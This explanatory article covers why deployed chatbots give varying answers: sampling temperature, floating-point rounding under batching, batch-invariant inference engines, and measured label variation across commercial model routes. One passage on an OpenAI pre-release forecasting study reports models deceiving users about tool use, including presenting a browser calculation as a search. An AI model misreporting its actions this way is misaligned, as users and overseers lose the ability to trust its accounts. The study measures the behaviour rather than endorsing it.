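# Why deployed chatbots are hard to predict and regression-test, and whether their newness excuses their errors

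## What would it take to predict or regression-test a chatbot?

Most chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, now run on a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. An update can also worsen an ability that its maker didn't mean to change, which programmers call a regression. A regression test, repeated after each change, checks that the earlier behaviour is still there. Such tests have worked for ordinary software for decades, but whether they can work for chatbots depends on how a chatbot produces its text and how many of its parts can change.

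### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The text so far, including the user's message and any instructions placed before it, is the context. From the context the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, known as logits, can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

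$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Software called a decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context. The computation then repeats for the next token.

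Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot whether a worn pair can go back, and suppose only three tokens are in play for the first word of the reply: "Yes" with a score of 2, "No" with 1 and "Maybe" with 0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "Yes" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 66.5%. The same scores give different odds at lower temperatures:

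| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores before the exponential is applied, which shifts probability from the other tokens to the leading one. At a temperature of 0.1, the chatbot opens with "No" about once in 22,000 replies. At zero, the formula would divide by zero. Software that offers this setting usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, as the tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains.

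Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different draw can change everything after it. A reply that opens with "Yes" goes on to explain how to send the shoes back. Small chances of a different draw also add up over a long reply. If the most likely token had a 99% probability at every step, the chatbot would pick it every time in only about 13% of 200-token replies. The stakes are higher when a chatbot can act. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service system in which a difference of a few tokens determines whether the software looks up an order or passes the dispute to a human.

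The output is still repeatable in principle. The "random" draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The tutorial includes a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, gives both the same seed and checks that they write the same text. The match depends on identical weights, context, settings and arithmetic, and commercial services seldom let users control all of these. Even at temperature zero, rounding can vary with the other requests a server is processing, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs.

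Users of many current models cannot set the temperature to zero anyway. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tried to do so on fourteen commercial deployments, each a model accessed through a particular service. Eight rejected the setting. Four more, all Google's, accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model's temperature must be 1.0 or left unset.

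### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The model is only one part of what a user talks to. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine the scores. A new version has new weights, so instructions written for the old one can stop working. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a line in the prompt that told it to answer without deliberating. In Anthropic's tests, the same line did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at length at its medium effort setting and above. If an operator relied on that line and set a tight token limit, the new version may reach the limit before it writes any of its answer.

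The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. A single sentence in it can affect the chatbot's output. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the replies less wordy. That instruction, combined with other changes to the prompt, lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

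The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools, memory and settings. It greatly affected scores in a test of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize organisation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. A score from this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

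Retrieval and memory add material to the context, such as passages from a company's documents, search results and earlier conversations. If the shoe shop rewrites its returns page, the chatbot's answers can change even though nobody has changed the model. Faults in memory can look like a loss of ability. Willison (2026) highlights a change Anthropic shipped to Claude Code in March 2026, which was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn of the session, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive.

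Filters screen requests and replies. Claude Fable 5.2 runs behind safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request, and a developer can arrange for an older Claude model to answer the declined ones. Two customers of the same product may therefore get answers from different models. The servers may also affect the output. When Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts five times in a day to one version of Claude Haiku 4.5, the full output varied on 31 of them through Anthropic's service and on 2 through Amazon's.

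Different parties control these layers, though the user sees a single product. The operator writes the system prompt and chooses the documents, and the provider usually controls the weights and the servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights did not change during the six weeks of complaints in spring 2026. Users were right that the product had got worse, but testing the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

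### Three kinds of variation

People who call a chatbot unpredictable may mean any of three things. Nondeterminism is variation in the same system's responses to identical requests. Prompt sensitivity is variation in responses to requests that mean the same thing but differ in wording or format. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) suggests testing programming assistants with such a pair, "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order". Drift is change over time in a service that keeps the same name.

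A chatbot can have one of these three properties without the others. A fully deterministic chatbot could still give customers contradictory answers, always saying "Yes" to one phrasing of the returns question and "No" to another. A service might also give one stable answer all through Monday and a different one all through Tuesday. Suzuki found a mild form of this in Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was labelling whether documents met a requirement. On each of two days, the model gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, but for one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label changed from the first day to the second. The model's identifier had not changed, and a test run on only one day would have missed the difference.

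The opposite mistake is to see drift where there is only noise. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how much more money models chose to invest when an applicant had an elite education. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this premium shifted over five weeks. But it had changed just as much between the first and second halves of a single earlier run, from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations, so the audit attributed the later shift to instability. The change within that run may itself be chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correction for 32 comparisons. Either way, two measurements five weeks apart could not establish that the service had changed. That would require repeated runs with the same wording at each date, and a difference between the dates larger than the spread among runs on the same date.

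### One exact answer, or a rate of failure

Predicting a chatbot's exact reply is very hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token sequences. To know which one will appear, a forecaster has to run the model with the same weights, context, settings, random numbers and arithmetic as the live service.

Predicting how often a kind of failure occurs requires much less. In the shoe shop at temperature 1, nobody can predict whether the reply to the next customer will open with "No", but about 2,450 of 10,000 customers who ask the question in those words will get that opening. An operator can estimate such a rate by sampling many replies, judging each one and counting the failures.

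An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), tested how well this works for a real product before its release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had the unreleased model write the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they graded real traffic in the same way and compared the rates. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For disallowed content, when a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts.

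For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better in the categories where rates changed. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator but present the result as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the released model produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. The team attributes most of its large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which better engineering could reduce.

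Very rare failures are harder to find with any such method. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how products often receive orders of magnitude more queries than their tests include. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 requests, a set of 1,000 tests will find no failures about 90% of the time, but a million requests will produce about a hundred. The paper proposes measuring how close the test replies come to failing and extrapolating from that.

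People commonly excuse harm that nobody could have foreseen, so the difference between a single reply and a rate of wrong answers matters for blame. Although the shoe shop could not have foreseen the wrong answer one customer received, an afternoon of sampling would have revealed that a quarter of its customers would receive one. The excuse is stronger when failures are rarer and when the conditions of use are further from anything the maker could have sampled.

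### What a regression test takes for granted

Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, define a test in ordinary software as an identifier, an input and the output that the specification requires for that input. Suppose the shoe shop's website has a function that computes the last day for returns, 30 days after purchase. One test enters a purchase date of 1 March and checks that the result is 31 March. In November a programmer adds a rule that gives December purchases 60 days, and reruns the old tests. The function now returns 30 April for the 1 March purchase, so the test fails. The programmer then knows that the program is wrong and that the fault is almost certainly in the new lines, which have applied the holiday rule to the whole year.

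That inference rests on three assumptions, the most basic being that the output is repeatable. If the function had returned 31 March on some runs and 30 April on others, a single failure would be weak evidence about the new code. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that traditional software is deterministic, which is a fair rule of thumb but not quite true. Programmers have long dealt with flaky tests, which can pass or fail without any change to the code being tested. *What Made This Test Flake?* (2022) notes that the standard way to detect flaky tests is to rerun them, which takes time, and that developers start to ignore real failures too when flaky tests pile up. Chatbot output normally varies in this way.

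A regression test also needs a clear right answer. The test oracle is the part of a test that determines whether a result is correct, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) observes that a test is only as good as its oracle. For the returns function, the oracle compares two dates. A chatbot could correctly reply "31 March", "the end of the month" or "you have thirty days, so until the 31st", but a character-by-character comparison with any one of these would reject the other two. Huo and colleagues call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of replies counts as correct. Someone has to decide where that range ends.

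Finally, the tester must control what changed. Rothermel and Harrold's formal condition is that everything that can influence the output, except the program's code, stays as it was when the old version ran. They conceded in 1996 that this is not always practical, and the obstacles they named included nondeterminism, dependence on time and contact with the outside world. Software testers therefore knew of the difficulty long before chatbots made it much worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that a company rerun its tests whenever it changes the model version, prompt templates, retrieval method or body of documents. An operator can do this for every item on the list, provided someone knows about the change. If a provider alters its servers or filters without notice, nothing prompts the operator to run the tests.

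## Why can the same prompt get different answers with randomness switched off?

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but identical requests to an unaltered model can still produce different text. The model's scores for possible next words shift slightly between runs, because computers round when they add and the order in which they add depends on how busy the server is.

### Rounding and the order of addition

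Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. Horace He illustrates the resulting rounding with three-digit decimal numbers in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format only has room for 1.25 × 10³. The computer therefore stores 1250, and no later step can recover the missing 3.4.

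The rounding error depends on the order of addition. Suppose two bug-free programs add 1230, 23.4, 23.4 and 23.4, rounding to three significant digits after each step. The exact sum is 1300.2. The first program adds from left to right and gets 1250, then 1270, then 1290. The second adds the numbers in pairs and gets 1250 and 46.8, which together make 1296.8, or 1300 after rounding.

BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. In their example, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives different results in BF16 but the same result in FP32, a 32-bit format.

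### How other users' requests change a sum

A model computes its scores through many long sums. GPUs, the processors that run most large models, do thousands of additions at once, so much of their capacity goes unused when they have too little work. An inference engine, the software that runs a model for many users, therefore groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size keeps changing.

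The size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up a sum. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with two processing cores and a request that needs the total of four numbers. When the request is alone, one core would sit idle, so the software has each core add two of the numbers and then combines the results. When four requests arrive together, there is enough work for both cores without splitting any sums, so a single core adds each request's four numbers in order. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1300 on a quiet server and 1290 on a busy one.

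Other users' requests can affect a reply only through the shape of the batch, not through their text. Some changes of shape have no effect. In tests reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), certain batch sizes gave identical outputs because the same order of addition can be used for a whole group of sizes.

Random timing inside the GPU is usually not the cause, though programmers often say it is. In their explanation, parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its part to a running total as it finishes, so the total varies with the order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation from the paper by Yuan and colleagues and calls it incomplete. Some GPU programs do add numbers this way, but the computation that turns a context into scores usually doesn't. Either there are enough requests for each core to do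 whole sums by itself, or the software splits the sums and combines the pieces in a set order. He's post includes a short test in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gets the same bits every time.

A whole server would also repeat its results exactly if it received the same requests together. No individual user can arrange that, because other users' requests are part of the input. The unpredictability comes from the traffic, so servers that use other types of processor have the same problem. To fix it, the code has to add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, a property called batch invariance. It doesn't have to control the timing of threads, because the variation doesn't come from there.

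### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the most probable token stays the same. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs that produced the same text up to a certain point. In one run, "know" then had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

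In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how such flips affect whole replies. They sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one at a time, and then again at six per second so that the server batched them. Each reply was 512 tokens long. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched throughout. But after the first differing token, the next difference usually followed almost immediately.

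Flips add up over a long reply just as random draws do. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance that a 1,000-token answer diverges somewhere is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

For a 100-token answer the figure is about 10%, and for 5,000 tokens, a modest length for a model that reasons before it answers, it is over 99%. The formula simplifies by treating every token as equally risky, when the risk is concentrated at the few tokens where the top candidates are nearly tied. According to *MarginGate* (2026), an engine that could identify in advance where two runs would diverge could restore identical output with fewer than 2.4 corrections per reply on average, on every model and batch shape tested.

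Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, letting each reply run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant code, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout.

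That is strong evidence about the cause, since only the code for the arithmetic had changed. But it covers only one prompt, and both birthplaces are right because Queens is part of New York City, so it is weak evidence about how much users should worry.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the effect on answers. The researchers ran 1,319 school-level maths problems at temperature zero through SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, at three levels of load. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). With Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. An operator who watched only that score would miss that a user asking one of the 33 questions could get a right answer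 at one level of load and a wrong one at another.

### Precision and hardware

Besides load, the type and number of GPUs can change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on several benchmarks at temperature zero, using twelve setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups.

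The paper's summary describes this as "up to 9% variation", which understates the spread. With twelve results, a standard deviation of that size means that the best and worst setups were more than 17 points apart. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, though, so a few flipped answers can change the score substantially. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The length of its replies varied much more. On AIME, the standard deviation in length for a single question averaged more than 9,000 tokens, compared with one or two hundred for the two models that did not reason at length first.

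On the 500-problem set, over 90% of that model's answers diverged between setups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, which keeps more digits. But FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time. As a compromise, the team wrote LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than FP32.

Higher precision makes a flip less likely but does not remove its cause, because FP32 also rounds. Batch invariance removes the effect of load completely, but it normally does not help when a request moves to a different type of GPU. A provider with several types of GPU could therefore run batch-invariant code on every machine and still give two answers to the same prompt. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that addresses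 this problem by limiting the arithmetic to standard operations that different GPUs round in the same way.

### Keeping the order fixed

To make a model batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite the three operations in which a GPU adds up long lists of numbers.

- **Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, and to do so it sums their squares. In the batch-invariant version, a single core always handles a token's whole list. This leaves cores idle when the batch is small, which He accepts because small batches run quickly anyway.
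- **Matrix multiplication** does most of the model's work. Fast libraries switch methods according to the size of the batch, and for small ones they may split each sum among several cores. He's version uses one method for every size, at a cost of about 20% in speed compared with Nvidia's standard library.
- **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text. It's the hardest of these operations to fix, because an engine may also process a long prompt in pieces or reuse results that it stored earlier. The new code first puts stored and fresh values into one consistent layout. It then cuts the sum into pieces of a fixed size. For 1,000 tokens, that means three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary code might choose four pieces of 250 one moment and a different number the next.

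He timed the result by having a server with one GPU write 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The ordinary version of vLLM, another popular open-source engine, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and an improved attention routine cut that to 42, still 62% longer than the ordinary version. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. SGLang's developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

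The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since built batch-invariant code into both the training and the serving of its V4 family, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the loss of speed as minimal.

### The engines of 2026

Using a deterministic mode for one request slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second from SGLang with eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and the speed fell to 415.

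The LLM-42 engine generates tokens in the ordinary way and checks them afterwards. It feeds a fixed number of recent tokens back through the model in a batch of constant shape, so the order of addition in the check never varies. If the check produces a different token, the engine discards the original and everything after it, then continues from the corrected text. The user sees only tokens that have passed. Requests that don't need repeatability skip the check. When one request in eleven was deterministic, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second.

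How well this works depends on how often the engine has to recompute tokens. In the team's offline tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it recomputed at most 11% of them. Zhao and colleagues, who built a rival system, found more waste on other models. The check rejected 18% of tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a rounding error can change which sub-networks a token goes through, which turns a small difference into a larger one. *MarginGate* proposes checking only tokens that were nearly tied with an alternative.

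The rival system, CoRun, keeps the fast code and makes every batch the same shape. It processes each prompt by itself, then pads the batch that generates the replies to a fixed number of places, 256 in the main tests, using dummy entries where necessary. One step of token generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary code, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant code. CoRun suits large jobs that keep the places full. With a single active request, it became slower than batch-invariant code once it had to fill more than 64 places. The direct test of determinism covered only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per reply, so for long replies the claim of determinism relies on a mathematical argument that assumes fixed hardware and software.

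Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, set a stricter standard. They call an engine deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and random seed get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. This must hold however the engine batches requests, splits prompts or reuses stored results. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang mostly met the standard on Llama 3.1 8B, but in one SGLang configuration, the scores from reading a text matched those from generating it in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

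On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, every configuration failed some comparisons of every type. One vLLM configuration produced matching scores in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between prompts split in different ways. A mismatch in the scores can leave the reply unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. Still, an operator who turns on a "deterministic" setting would be wise to test it on the model they will run.

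Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also has computer-checked proofs that scheduling and stored results can't alter the scores if the compiler and the GPU behave as assumed. The newest of these systems, Detent, dates from November 2026. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine chooses among them according to the batch. Detent fixes those choices before the service starts and tunes them to the traffic the operator expects.

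| System | Developers | Speed in their tests | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues | 2% below ordinary speed with one deterministic request in eleven | Checks briefly stall all requests; cannot reuse stored results between turns of a conversation |
| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues | 15–324% more output than batch-invariant code | Slow when few requests are active |
| Vosti | Qin and colleagues | Generates tokens 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes; slower than ordinary modes | One GPU only; no mixture-of-experts models |
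| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 times the ordinary time per token, against 1.67–10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes | Up to 4.17 times slower if tuned for the wrong traffic |

The rows come from tests with different models, loads and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Xin and colleagues did run one direct comparison between Detent and LLM-42, which was adapted to their version of SGLang. Even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic, its typical delay was 15–20% longer than Detent's with all requests deterministic. If these results carry over to commercial services, a provider could offer repeatable answers with between a few per cent and a sixth more time per token. The slowdown was a good reason not to offer them in 2025, but it is now a much weaker one.

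### Is determinism desirable?

Developers want repeatable output for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The training code has to recompute the probability of every token the model wrote. If it rounds differently from the engine that generated the text, the model learns from slightly wrong numbers. In one run by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with the ordinary engine. With Detent, the two calculations matched exactly, training stayed stable, and the reward reached 0.843.

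Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that "deterministic inference kills". They point out that a language model defines a probability for every possible reply, and that a single fixed reply hides most of that information, including how unsure the model is, which other lines of reasoning it might have followed, and which dangerous replies it would give on rare occasions.

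They tested 17 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, on four language-understanding tasks, using both the original questions and reworded versions. For each question, they collected one answer at temperature zero, then took the majority answer from ten runs at temperature 0.7. They then measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept on the reworded questions. Claude, for example, kept 85–91% with the majority vote and 79–82% with the single answer.

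This experiment compares one answer with a vote of ten. It doesn't settle whether an engine should be repeatable, because sampling can be repeatable too. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, and according to LMSYS, the same input and seed then always yield the same sample, even above temperature zero. A tester could draw ten varied answers with ten seeds, take the vote, and get the same ten answers the following week. Batching is also a poor substitute for sampling, because it changes the output only where a rounding error tips a near-tie. The Feynman replies, for example, were identical for the first 102 tokens. Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes "indispensable" for debugging and regression testing, but object to making them the norm for deployment and evaluation.

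Their warning about single answers does hold. The shoe shop's chatbot opens with "No" in about a quarter of its replies at temperature 1, but it would open with "Yes" every time at temperature zero. If the shop tested it at zero and deployed it at 1, no number of tests would reveal the problem. It would do better to test at temperature 1 and record a seed for each request, so it can replay any wrong answer.

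Repeatable answers are also not necessarily right. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of an engine that returns the same meaningless token every time, which satisfies their definition. A repeatable fault is easier to find and fix, but until someone fixes it, every customer who sends that prompt gets the wrong answer.

A deterministic engine guarantees the same answer only for identical prompts on an identical setup, so a reworded question can still get a different answer. When Xin and colleagues tuned Detent for a different load, the new settings could change the order in which numbers were added, and so change the text. A test that compares replies word for word with stored ones could therefore fail after a routine server adjustment, even if the weights haven't changed.

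## How much do deployed models vary from call to call and from month to month?

Rounding, batching and random draws explain why a chatbot can give different answers to the same request. Suzuki provides the most detailed evidence of how often a paying customer would see this with current models. In October 2026, Suzuki sent identical requests to fourteen deployments of seven models. All fourteen returned different text for some of the requests, and twelve changed their verdict at least once.

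### Ten identical requests

Suzuki took the task from the regulation of medical devices, where experts check a product's documents against a list of requirements and record a judgment on each one. The models had to draft these judgments for blood glucose meters. Each prompt contained public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one requirement. The reply had to contain a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short reason, and passages quoted from the documents. The 70 prompts ranged from about 12,000 to about 500,000 characters. Suzuki sent each prompt to every deployment five times on one day and five times on the next, with temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the deployment accepted those settings.

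The table gives the results for the first day. The three middle columns show the number of prompts, out of 70, whose five replies were not all the same.

| Model | Route | Label | Cited passages | Any text | Chance that two replies differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 3 | 52 | 0% |
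| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 1 | 3 | 61 | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 10 | 28 | 70 | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude API | 13 | 42 | 70 | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 14 | 42 | 70 | 10.4% |
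| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Azure OpenAI | 10 | 15 | 70 | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API | 14 | 20 | 70 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |

The last column is the fairest to compare with other experiments, because the counts can only grow as a tester adds runs. GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure varied most, with two replies giving different labels about one time in seven. Some of the variation in the GPT-6 rows comes from replies that hit the length limit before they gave a readable answer, which happened on 39 calls over the two days. Suzuki counted these replies as different in every column.

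Most of the label changes involved an uncertain reply. Across all deployments, the label changed in 101 cases on the first day, and in 81 of those at least one of the five replies was "Cannot determine". Some of the others were direct contradictions. Claude Opus 5.5 switched between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" on five prompts, counting its two routes separately, without returning "Cannot determine".

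Cost limited the study to only five runs. If a model departs from its usual label 20% of the time, all five runs will still agree about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At the usual 95% confidence level, five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So a zero in the table means that Suzuki saw no change, which is not enough to call any single prompt stable. The evidence is somewhat better for the whole set of prompts. If no label changes on 70 prompts, the share of similar prompts that would show a change in five runs is probably below 4.2%.

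### The verdict and the evidence for it

One requirement was that a study should include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled it "Satisfied" and quoted a passage about a study with ten meters. In the next run, it labelled it "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, where testers took two readings with each of five meters. In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine".

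The quoted evidence changed more often than the label in twelve of the fourteen deployments, and in the other two neither changed. Claude Haiku 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, gave the same label on every run for 57 prompts, but for 30 of those it cited different passages from one run to another. Suzuki treated two quotations as matching if they overlapped by even one character, so these counts of changed evidence are more likely too low than too high.

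This matters because a human checker relies on the passage. The shoe shop's chatbot might always reply "Yes, you can return them" but base this on the 30-day rule in one reply and on the rule for faulty goods in another. A test that looked only for "Yes" would pass every time, even though customers would leave with different ideas of what they were entitled to.

Suzuki measured whether the replies agreed, not whether they were right, so these figures are not error rates. A deployment with a zero in every column could still be wrong on all 70 prompts. A high rate of contradiction does set a minimum on the number of errors, because at most one of two contradictory replies can be right.

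### Routes, days and caches

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the route affected the cited passages as well as the wording. The passages changed on 11 prompts through Anthropic and on 1 through Amazon. The difference in labels, 4 against 0, could be chance. Both routes served the same snapshot, dated 1 October 2025. According to *The next generation of Claude Models*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. If so, the difference came from the servers or another part of the service, though Suzuki, who could only observe the services from outside, does not name a cause. Someone who tested the model through Amazon and then deployed it through Anthropic would have overestimated its stability.

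In the other models, the label was about equally stable through both routes. But the stability of the two Gemini models' text differed between routes. Over both days, the text from Gemini 3.8 Flash varied on 22 prompts through the Gemini API and on 41 through Google's Agent Platform.

In thirteen of the fourteen deployments, labels differed no more between the two days than within a single day, so most of what an operator might take for overnight drift was ordinary noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved differently. One or two of its labels changed overnight, and the text of its replies differed more between days than within a day. Pairs of replies from the same day had different text 1% to 9% of the time, depending on the day and the route. Pairs from different days had different text 18% of the time through one route and 52% through the other.

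A second case appeared in a follow-up test with shorter prompts. On 14 October, Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon gave the same reply, word for word, each time it received the same prompt, and this held for all 49 prompts. On 15 October, two replies to the same prompt differed about 24% of the time.

Caching is one possible source of such differences. Providers often store the work they have done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, called through the Gemini API, caching was strongly associated with variation in the replies. Replies to two same-day calls differed in 0.2% of pairs when neither call had used stored work, 99.8% when exactly one had, and 45% when both had. The labels stayed the same throughout. Through OpenAI's routes, caching made no visible difference.

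### Load alone, on one server

To see how much variation batching alone can cause, Suzuki ran open models on a single machine, where one thing could be changed at a time. Eight programs sent the 70 prompts at once to Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with public weights, at temperature zero. With batch invariance on, all 350 replies were identical and matched those from an earlier run that sent the prompts one by one. With it off, the text changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the text changed on 50 of the 57 prompts that fitted into its context and the label on 4, but neither changed when batch invariance was on. Batch invariance made the Gemma run take 18% longer.

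Other users' traffic can therefore change a verdict as well as its wording. Five prompts in 70 is close to the six on which GPT-6 Astra changed its label through OpenAI's service, but this does not prove that batching caused those changes, since GPT-6 Astra also ran with its default random sampling. The newer Qwen3.8-27B changed its label on 12 prompts, and Suzuki could not try batch invariance as a remedy because the software did not support it for that model.

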